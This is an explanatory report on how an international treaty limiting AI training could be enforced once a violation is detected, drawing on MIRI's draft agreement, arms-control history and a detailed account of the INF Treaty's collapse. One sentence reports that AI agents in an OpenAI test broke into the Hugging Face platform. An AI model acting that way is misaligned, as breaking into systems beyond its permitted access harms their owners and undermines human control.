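# Enforcing international limits on AI after a violation is detected

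## What an agreement to limit AI would restrict, and what monitors could see

An international agreement to limit AI would be a treaty that bars governments, and companies on their territory, from building AI systems above some level of capability. No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted one in full and studied how its parties could check each other's compliance. This checking, usually called verification, relies on inspections, sensors and intelligence. The treaty could fail even if verification succeeded. If the United States knew for certain that a Chinese laboratory was training a forbidden system, or China knew the same of an American one, that knowledge alone would not stop the training. The enforcement gap is the difference between knowing that an actor is breaking a limit and being able and willing to make it stop.

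### Training runs, chips and the case for limits

Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Computers set these weights during a training run, in which they process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the system's outputs. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Producing one answer with the finished system, called inference, takes far less computation than training it.

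The biggest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An ordinary computer could not finish one in a lifetime, so developers connect thousands of AI chips, processors that do many multiplications at once, in data centres. The H100, made by the American company NVIDIA, is a common reference for comparing computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A government that wanted to limit AI could try to restrict any of its ingredients, but most of them are hard to control. Algorithms are ideas, and model weights are files that people can copy. Chips are easier to control because they are physical, expensive, and come from very few places. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superhuman AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft treaty, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates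 most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to fabricate them. A treaty can also set a numerical limit on computation, and inspectors can estimate how much is used, whereas nobody can tell from a half-trained system how dangerous it will be.

Most of the people behind these proposals worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that developers could end up with a system that outperforms people at everything and pursues something nobody wanted, because developers do not program an AI's goals directly and cannot read its weights well enough to find out what goals training has produced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences. Of those who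 answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey measures opinions about a technology that does not yet exist, and most respondents gave a lower figure. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result. The paper argues that a 10% risk of extinction is enough to justify an agreement, since no government would accept that much risk from a nuclear plant.

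A national law alone may not be enough to limit AI, because developers in other countries could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and Thiergart, two MIRI researchers, allowed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the United States might need no agreement if export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights kept frontier development inside the country. Domestic regulation could then be enough, at least in the short term, though this depends on an American lead large enough to last.

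### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement text that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 has fifteen articles and centres on two limits for training runs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them during training. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

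Companies have already trained models above the Strict Threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By 2025 about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They describe their figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

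Under a third threshold, any cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s must be kept in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold in about eighteen days and the Strict Threshold in about five years. A thousand would reach the Strict Threshold in about a month. The owner of an unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but would struggle to break the ban without linking the cluster to those of many other owners.

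The drafters use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, in three years the same sixteen chips could do in about ten weeks what now takes them five years. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they allow for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Without the restriction, however, monitors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

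An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides unanimously. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, inspects sites and updates definitions, and a run in the monitored band needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Other states join later, and the drafters hope that nearly all will. The arrangement reflects who has the chips and the laboratories, but it also means that the two states best placed to build a superintelligence must both agree before the Council can act against anyone, including either of them. Other articles set deadlines for answering an accusation and rules for withdrawal and, as a last resort, for the use of force.

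### What monitors could see

The drafters are fairly confident about detection. Their method is to find the chips first and then establish what the chips are doing.

For the first step, intelligence services and police would combine sales and shipping records, mandatory declarations, readings of electricity use, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because chips pass through a narrow supply chain where monitors can count them. A hidden building can be hard to spot, and a violator may not need a big one, since advances in distributed training let several smaller sites act as one. Inspectors could start by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later chips might report their own location, but only if engineers can stop owners from tampering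 with them.

The draft agreement calls for finding existing chips as well as newly made ones. Even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock, the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, because a stockpile that is small next to the world total may still be big enough for a prohibited run.

The second step is harder. In one approach, which resembles an audit, a data centre keeps a register of what every chip did and for how long. Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs to check that the register is accurate, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained hours are too few to hide a violation. If a site with a thousand H100s can account for 95% of its time, the missing 5% could provide about 5 × 10²² FLOP a month on the figures above, a twentieth of the Strict Threshold. Over twenty months, that would add up to the full threshold.

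An agreement could also cap the flow of data in and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a chip answering questions needs to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections among themselves and a very slow one to the outside, which could serve users but would be nearly useless in a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, but they would not have to read anyone's code, which makes the limit easier for a suspicious government to accept.

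Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the vast majority of the methods in their 2024 report needed years of research and development before anyone could use them. Re-running jobs requires a computing centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which they call "a tall order". Inferring from power consumption whether chips are training a model or answering queries is unlikely to be foolproof against a capable state that is trying to deceive. They argue that access can often substitute for technology, so inspectors can make up for sensors that do not exist yet. The MIRI draft accordingly begins with people on site. This seems reasonable, but it only works while the host lets the inspectors in.

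Research is even harder to monitor, because coming up with new ideas doesn't use electricity that inspectors could detect. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblower schemes and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors could also check the permitted medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

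Even if all of this monitoring works, it only prevents governments from cheating in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their "methods for detecting covert violations of the agreement do not prevent overt violations". A government that still wants the forbidden system can expel the inspectors and continue openly, and a state that never signed has no inspectors. For such cases, the draft agreement relies on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, whatever other means countries have to disrupt the work. Scher and Thiergart had left enforcement out of the scope of their study.

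### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits how capable an AI system a state or company may build, though governments have discussed the subject often this year. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026) reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI guardrails once before the autumn and signed nothing.

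In September the subject dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, summarises the week. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

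Days later his own government agreed to a modest step. After Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only ASI) and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match, though the Chinese one uses the word AI instead. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

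Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimal joint guardrails, but neither government has said what these are. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most specific result was an agreement, described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Even if both honour it, the agreement governs how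 armies use AI and does not limit what anyone builds. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its treaty immediately and suggests they work toward it in three stages. They would first make joint commitments and track chips domestically, then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of big training runs, and finally negotiate limits. The September channel seems to be part of the second stage, though neither government has announced any duty to give notice of training runs.

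A serious enough accident might lead within months to a treaty that now looks decades away, and its parties might even get the inspectors, cameras and chip registers that the drafters want. They would still have to decide what to do if inspectors reported that a member had started a prohibited training run and the member said it intended to finish.

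## The steps between detecting a violation and stopping it

If a government openly says that it will finish a forbidden training run, the violation is already known, and the remaining question is whether anyone will make it stop. Fred Iklé, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, wrote about this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. He argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless it also feared consequences that outweighed its gains. Most of the debate then was about detection, because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. As Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, by early 1963 the two sides were haggling over the number of inspections, with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, having offered three a year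 and Washington wanting seven.

### Iklé's question

Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961) that a government has little reason to obey if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even if inspectors are almost sure to catch it. Roberts (2001) quotes the article at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

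Iklé considered four kinds of response. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly and their outrage rarely leads to anything that hurts the violator. He thought political responses by the injured country, such as sanctions, would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought they would be hard to keep up, because the injured government might value its long-term policies more than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded.

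The other two kinds are military. The injured country could restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, for instance by resuming its own nuclear tests. This is a weak deterrent, because a cheat comes out ahead if undetected and, if caught, ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In an AI agreement, restoring the balance would mean that the other parties restart the training runs they signed the agreement to avoid.

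Finally, the injured country could go beyond restoration by treating the violation as proof of hostile intent and arming itself more heavily than before. The violator might then end up weaker for having cheated. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this was the best deterrent, but it requires what he called a "double sacrifice" from the enforcer, which has to spend more on defence and accept the risk of an arms race. He was pessimistic that democracies would do it.

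Four decades later, Roberts found that governments had far more tools. The United States had joined over 30 arms control agreements, many with their own inspectors or commissions for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for the main treaties. But he found few cases where anyone had restored compliance, except where the regime had changed, as in Russia. He concluded that "the problem itself has changed hardly at all".

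He also noticed a difficulty that had grown as treaties gained members, which is that a violation may threaten only some of them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's weapons. A superintelligence might be different, since MIRI argues that it would endanger everyone wherever it was built, but this helps only if governments believe it.

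The historical record mostly supports Iklé's pessimism. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea. The treaty partners failed to prevent the violation in all four cases, and only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation undone. Koch and colleagues chose these cases because they involved violations, so the cases don't show how often the fear of a response deters violations. But they say that agreements nobody ever violated are "rare indeed".

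### Five steps

Stopping a violation takes five steps. Somebody has to detect the activity, establish who is responsible and that it breaks the agreement, decide to respond, and carry out the response. The response then has to succeed in stopping the project. If any step fails, the violator can continue.

Attribution can fail even when monitors see everything. Daley distinguishes a hidden cluster of chips, which is a detection problem, from a training run spread over several companies or countries, where monitors may know about every piece and still be unable to say who has exceeded the limit. The evidence also has to convince governments that did not collect it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to prove it. Roberts writes that many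 friendly governments stopped trusting American evidence as a result, and that some must also have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to agree to sanctions.

The decision to respond is political. In October 1983 William Clark, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, sent the president an article about the implications of Soviet cheating. The heading of his cover memo, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1983), ended with "So What?" Koch and colleagues suggest that the response depends mainly on which side cares more. In three of their four cases, the violator generally had more at stake than the enforcers. Germany wanted to be a great power again, while Britain and France were tired of enforcing Versailles by 1927.

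A response may also fade or fail. By 2001 sanctions on Iraq were still formally in place, but more and more countries were ignoring them. The response to North Korea failed even more clearly. The Security Council identified the violation, agreed on a response and passed repeated resolutions from 2006 onwards, but North Korea still carried out its sixth nuclear test in September 2017.

### When a violator has reason to cheat

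The size of the enforcement gap depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that other governments detect a violation and attribute it, *r* the chance that they then respond, and *s* the chance that the response stops the project. The enforcement gap is the difference between *p* and *p* × *r* × *s*, the chance that they both detect the violation and stop it. If *p* is 0.95, *r* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.9, other governments will find out 95% of the time but stop the project only about 17% of the time.

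Now suppose that the violator gains *G* if it finishes the project and pays a penalty *C* whenever others respond, whether or not they stop it. If complying is worth zero, an actor that maximises its expected payoff will defect when

(1 − *prs*)*G* − *prC* > 0

The first term is the gain multiplied by the chance that nobody stops the project. The second is the penalty multiplied by the chance of a response. With a gain of 100, a penalty of 20 and *s* at 0.9, the results are:

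| Situation | *p* | *r* | Expected value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, unlikely response | 0.95 | 0.2 | 79.1 |
| Perfect detection, unlikely response | 1 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Good detection, certain response | 0.95 | 1 | −4.5 |

Perfect detection barely changes the violator's calculation, because the violator already expected to get caught and get away with it. A guaranteed response would make cheating not worthwhile, and in this example the chance of a response has to reach about 96% to do so. If that chance stays at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 436, more than four times everything the violator hoped to gain. The response also has to work. If it is guaranteed but stops the project only half the time, cheating is still worth 33.5.

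The Krasnoyarsk radar fits this pattern. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. American officials thought a violation very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see such a large structure. The Soviet Union still built the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 km from the nearest border. Koch and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders expected a response they could tolerate.

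The numbers in the table are invented, and the gain, *G*, is the hardest to estimate. A government that expects a superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might put the gain at 1,000 instead of 100. Defecting would then be worth 126 even if a response were certain. A government that expects the same system to kill everyone would put the gain below zero and would not need to be deterred. MIRI hopes leaders will come to share this second view, but Scher and colleagues still want force available as a last resort against those who "wrongly perceive" superintelligence as beneficial.

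The formula leaves out false accusations. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, included them in a similar condition, which they worked out for the US-Soviet case at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They scored the possible outcomes for the inspected state from 0, for a false accusation, to 1, for cheating that nobody challenges. Getting caught is worth V₂, and compliance that the other side accepts is worth V₃. If *x* is the chance of catching a cheat and *y* the chance of clearing an honest state, the state complies as long as

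*x*(1 − V₂) + *y*V₃ > 1

A state has less reason to comply if it expects to be accused either way. Iraq shows how hard it can be to reach an honest verdict. It repeatedly broke its duty to disclose its weapons programmes, but after the 2003 invasion the coalition found that Iraq had already destroyed virtually all of the weapons, most of them soon after the 1991 war.

Lippitz and Strait assumed that the inspecting country always responds once it detects a banned item. Whether a state complies can depend on that assumption. If V₂ is 0.2, V₃ is 0.7, *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.95, the left side comes to about 1.39, so the state complies. If the inspecting country acts on only a fifth of its detections, the chance of a response to real cheating drops to 0.18, and an honest state's chance of being left alone rises to 0.99. The left side then falls to 0.84 and the state cheats, even though the sensors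 are the same.

Both conditions treat a state as one calculating person who knows the odds, and they treat cheating as a single decision, although governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate later. The first formula also counts a stopped project as worth nothing to the violator, although its researchers would probably have learned something. It sets the value of compliance at zero, which is too high if a government suspects that its rivals are already cheating. The probabilities also affect each other, since weak evidence makes a response less likely. Because of these simplifications, the exact thresholds should not be taken seriously, but the conclusion that detection alone is not enough still holds.

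### Acting in time

The five steps together must take less time than breakout, which is the time an actor needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts breaking the limits. If they take longer, the response can't stop the project, however determined the enforcers are.

The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy it. Six years was soon enough because the radar was still under construction and workers could take it apart. A trained model, however, is a file that can be copied. Daley points out that if monitors detect a training run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it, they have "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences that the parties have agreed beforehand, such as closer inspection or loss of market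 access.

Scher and colleagues wrote short deadlines into the MIRI draft for the same reason. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and 5 days to explain itself. They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days, and they think even 5 may be too long. An accuser that is not satisfied with the explanation can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

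If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the complaint. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, which must be unanimous, or for its later finding that a violation took place. The Council must make that finding before it can call for sanctions, recommend force or demand that the violator give up chips. A party could skip some of these steps by asking for an inspection at the outset, and the draft allows faster action in an emergency.

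By the drafters' figures, a violator with a thousand H100s would need nearly 12 days to reach the Strict Threshold, rather than the month estimated earlier, so it would be about halfway there after six days. Ten thousand H100s would need little more than a day, and a hundred thousand under three hours. Under the agreement, facilities of that size would have inspectors on site all the time, so detection should be almost immediate and the complaints procedure would matter less, but the remaining steps would take just as long.

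A training run can cross the threshold without producing a superintelligence, as existing models above it show. A run a thousand times larger than the threshold, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would take a hundred thousand H100s about four months at the same rate. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to build a superintelligence, or far more than enough with better algorithms, so the enforcers would not know how much time they had.

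The most reliable way to lengthen breakout time is to get rid of the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. Everyone would notice, and would have time for slow measures such as sanctions. They decided against this because people could no longer use today's AI models. Their draft instead keeps the chips in monitored facilities, where other states could more easily disable them, and lets the Council cap yearly production so that nobody can build up a large reserve. The drafters are "optimistic" that verification plus the political will to enforce would be sufficient. That answer is too easy, because political will was missing in most of the cases above.

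### Failures of detection and failures of enforcement

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what happens when an early step fails. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 without inspectors, but secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat and they could not prove otherwise. Western governments began to understand how big the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

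The United States and Britain then set up a joint process with Russia to bring it back into compliance. Roberts counts Russia among the few cases where a change of regime made a return to compliance possible, though he notes that doubts about its biological work remained in 2001. For most of the programme's life, other governments did not know enough to decide on a response. Inspectors or an earlier defector might have changed that.

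The United States had evidence that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it took six years to get the Soviet Union to act on it. More inspectors would not have shortened the dispute much. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles later collapsed over a violation that the United States had also detected.

The formula shows that money spent on better verification does more to deter violations when governments are likely to act on what they detect. With the same gain and penalty as before, suppose monitors initially have only a 10% chance of catching a violation. If a response is certain, raising that chance to 95% cuts the value of defecting from 89 to −4.5. If a response is only 20% likely, the same improvement cuts it from 97.8 to 79.1, and the violator still goes ahead.

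### Four kinds of actor outside the limits

All five steps matter against a covert defector, which stays in the agreement and hides what it is doing. Germany did this in the 1920s, when its army secretly evaded the Versailles limits and its government conceded as little as it could whenever the Allies found something. Fear of discovery restrained it somewhat, according to Koch and colleagues.

When a state defects openly, detection is no longer a problem, and enforcement depends only on whether other states are willing and able to respond. After Hitler came to power in 1933, Germany kept its growing violations secret for two years, then in 1935 he renounced the military limits. Britain and France protested but did nothing else. The German example also suggests that a covert defector may go public once it feels strong enough, so a slow response to early cheating can give it time to reach that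 point.

A withdrawing party uses the treaty's own withdrawal procedure. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003, a few months after the United States learned that it was secretly enriching uranium. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards if it tries to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that these conditions go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties, and they acknowledge the North Korean problem. A state that leaves to build a superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips, and if it refuses to give them up, it becomes an open defector that still has its hardware.

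A holdout, meaning a country that never signed the treaty, has not broken a commitment by ignoring its limits. India and Pakistan were outside the NPT when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on the restraint they wanted, but Roberts reports that the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. The MIRI draft would deny holdouts AI chips and would allow the same measures against a holdout building superintelligence as against a member doing so. But a holdout would have no duty to answer a complaint within five days, so other governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services even to learn that a project existed.

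## How the INF Treaty ended after a violation was detected

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in August 2019, after American officials spent six years trying to make Russia give up a missile that they said violated the treaty. Russia had developed the missile in secret and denied the violation when the United States confronted it. Despite good intelligence, powerful allies and plenty of time, the United States could not get Russia to destroy the missile.

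### What the treaty banned

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. No earlier treaty had abolished a class of weapons that both countries had already deployed and considered vital.

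The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and let inspectors watch the destruction. Inspectors could also make a limited number of short-notice visits, but only to listed sites, and each country could keep a permanent team outside one missile assembly plant in the other. These inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone, and from then on each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. The ban had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice. Either could also call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission to discuss complaints, but the commission could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed.

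### A missile tested in two halves

The treaty's testing exception let a country fire a naval or air-launched missile from land to any distance, as long as it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. The US State Department's compliance report of June 2020 describes how Russia used this exception to disguise a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. The Russian design bureau Novator had begun developing it in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. At the Kapustin Yar test range, engineers fired it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which would have been legal for a naval missile. They then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but kept those flights below 500 km. Although neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, together they gave Russia a missile that could be launched from a truck to a forbidden distance.

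American intelligence agencies noticed the tests in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official who handled the dispute, told Congress in 2015 that the agencies realised only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration began briefing Congress in late 2011, confronted Russia in May 2013 and told its NATO allies in January 2014.

Some members of Congress suspected the administration of keeping quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that needed the Senate's approval. The Congressional Research Service thinks analysts probably could not have reached a confident judgement from just a few flights. The way Russia split its tests makes this plausible, and The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests the split also helps explain why Washington released no "smoking gun" earlier. Even so, five years passed between the first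 suspicious test and the first complaint to Moscow.

### From the finding to the end of the treaty

In July 2014 the State Department publicly declared that Russia had violated the treaty, and President Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin proposing talks. Experts from the two countries met that September and again in April 2015, without result. The Special Verification Commission had been dormant since 2000, but in October 2016 the United States called a session. Russia attended in November, as it was obliged to, but Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* reported no sign of progress.

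Russia apparently began deploying the missile in December 2016. General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the US military, confirmed this to Congress in March 2017 and said Russia showed no inclination to return to compliance. The Trump administration spent most of its first year on a review, then announced a combined diplomatic, economic and military strategy in December 2017. The commission met again within days but again did not resolve the dispute.

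On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. European leaders, including German Chancellor Angela Merkel, persuaded him to wait. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. For the United States, this meant verifiably destroying all 9M729 missiles, their launchers and their support equipment. The same day NATO's foreign ministers declared that the missile violated the treaty (UK government, *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*).

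Russia kept the missile, and on 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. In NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), the allies backed the decision and said Russia would bear "sole responsibility" if the treaty ended. Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation too, and signed the order in March. Topychkanov and Davis's *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* describes several more meetings that spring and summer, none of which made progress. The treaty ended on 2 August, eleven years after the first tests that worried American analysts.

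### Russia's denial and its counter-charges

For more than four years, Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. They could no longer say this after November 2017, when Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named the 9M729. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. Its Foreign Ministry also condemned American ultimatums and military pressure, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

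A year later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for Iskander, a permitted short-range system, and that it had covered less than 480 km when Russia fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017. The Defence Ministry said the missile was slightly longer than its legal predecessor because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

The figure is weak evidence of the missile's range under the treaty, which defined range as the distance a cruise missile could cover before running out of fuel, because a missile can turn, change altitude or come down with fuel left on any one flight. Ryabkov's claim also concerned a 2017 test, whereas the American case rested mainly on the earlier flights from the fixed launcher. Russia never answered questions about those flights, although the United States had given it the coordinates.

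Russia also accused the United States of three violations. Two of these were that American target missiles, used for testing missile defences, were themselves banned missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that the treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages in research, and that a drone that returns to base is an aircraft.

The third accusation was harder to dismiss. The United States had installed a missile defence site in Romania and planned another in Poland, both using a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from navy ships. Russia said that putting this launcher on land violated the treaty. American officials answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. They also had the better legal argument, because the treaty covered only launchers of ground-launched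 missiles and nobody had tested a Tomahawk from the land version. But the Congressional Research Service noted that Russia might be hard to convince, since it could not easily observe the difference, and suggested that the United States take extra steps for political reasons.

In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, refused, saying that looking at a missile would not show how far it could fly. Russia held its own display a week later, but showed only a launcher and a canister. The United States and most of its allies did not attend.

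### Public and secret evidence

The 2014 finding gave the public no details of the missile or the tests. The United States privately told Russia the names of the companies that built the missile, Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis, and the history and coordinates of the tests. Congress received classified versions of the compliance reports. The fullest public account was a November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, which explained the two kinds of test but included no flight data or images.

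Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. If so, every detail that strengthened the public case might also have helped Russia hide its next missile. Because the United States kept details secret, other governments had to take much of its case on trust. In July 2018, four years after the American finding, NATO's leaders said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". They dropped the qualification that December. The United States was less persuasive outside NATO. Russia's own resolution on the treaty failed in the UN General Assembly later that month by just 46 votes to 43, with 78 countries abstaining.

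Russia very probably violated the treaty, although the public evidence is still thinner than one would like. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises the 2020 report as a whole for offering little evidence for its accusations. But two American administrations with very different attitudes to arms control concluded that the missile broke the treaty, and every NATO government eventually agreed, including several that badly wanted to keep the treaty. It also counts against Russia that it pretended for a long time not to recognise its own missile.

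### What each American response achieved

The United States tried nearly everything short of force, as the State Department's own list of its efforts shows.

| Response | What the United States did | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Held over 30 senior-level meetings and six expert meetings between May 2013 and February 2019 | Russia denied the violation throughout |
| Publicity | Accused Russia in 2014 and named the missile in 2017 | Russia admitted that the missile existed |
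| Allied pressure | Briefed allies in Europe and Asia and secured seven NATO statements | NATO united behind the finding, but Russia kept the missile |
| Sanctions | Made it harder to export goods to Novator and Titan, two firms involved | Deployment continued |
| Military research | Began work in late 2017 on a conventional missile of its own, within the treaty's rules | Russia accused the United States of preparing to break the treaty |
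| Ultimatum | Gave Russia 60 days from December 2018 | Russia displayed a launcher and a canister |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Stopped observing the limits in February 2019 and left in August | Both countries became free to deploy |

Diplomacy may have delayed Russia's deployment of the missile, but it did not prevent it. Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that exposing the violation had restrained Russia, which knew that deploying the missile would confirm the accusation. Russia deployed it a year later.

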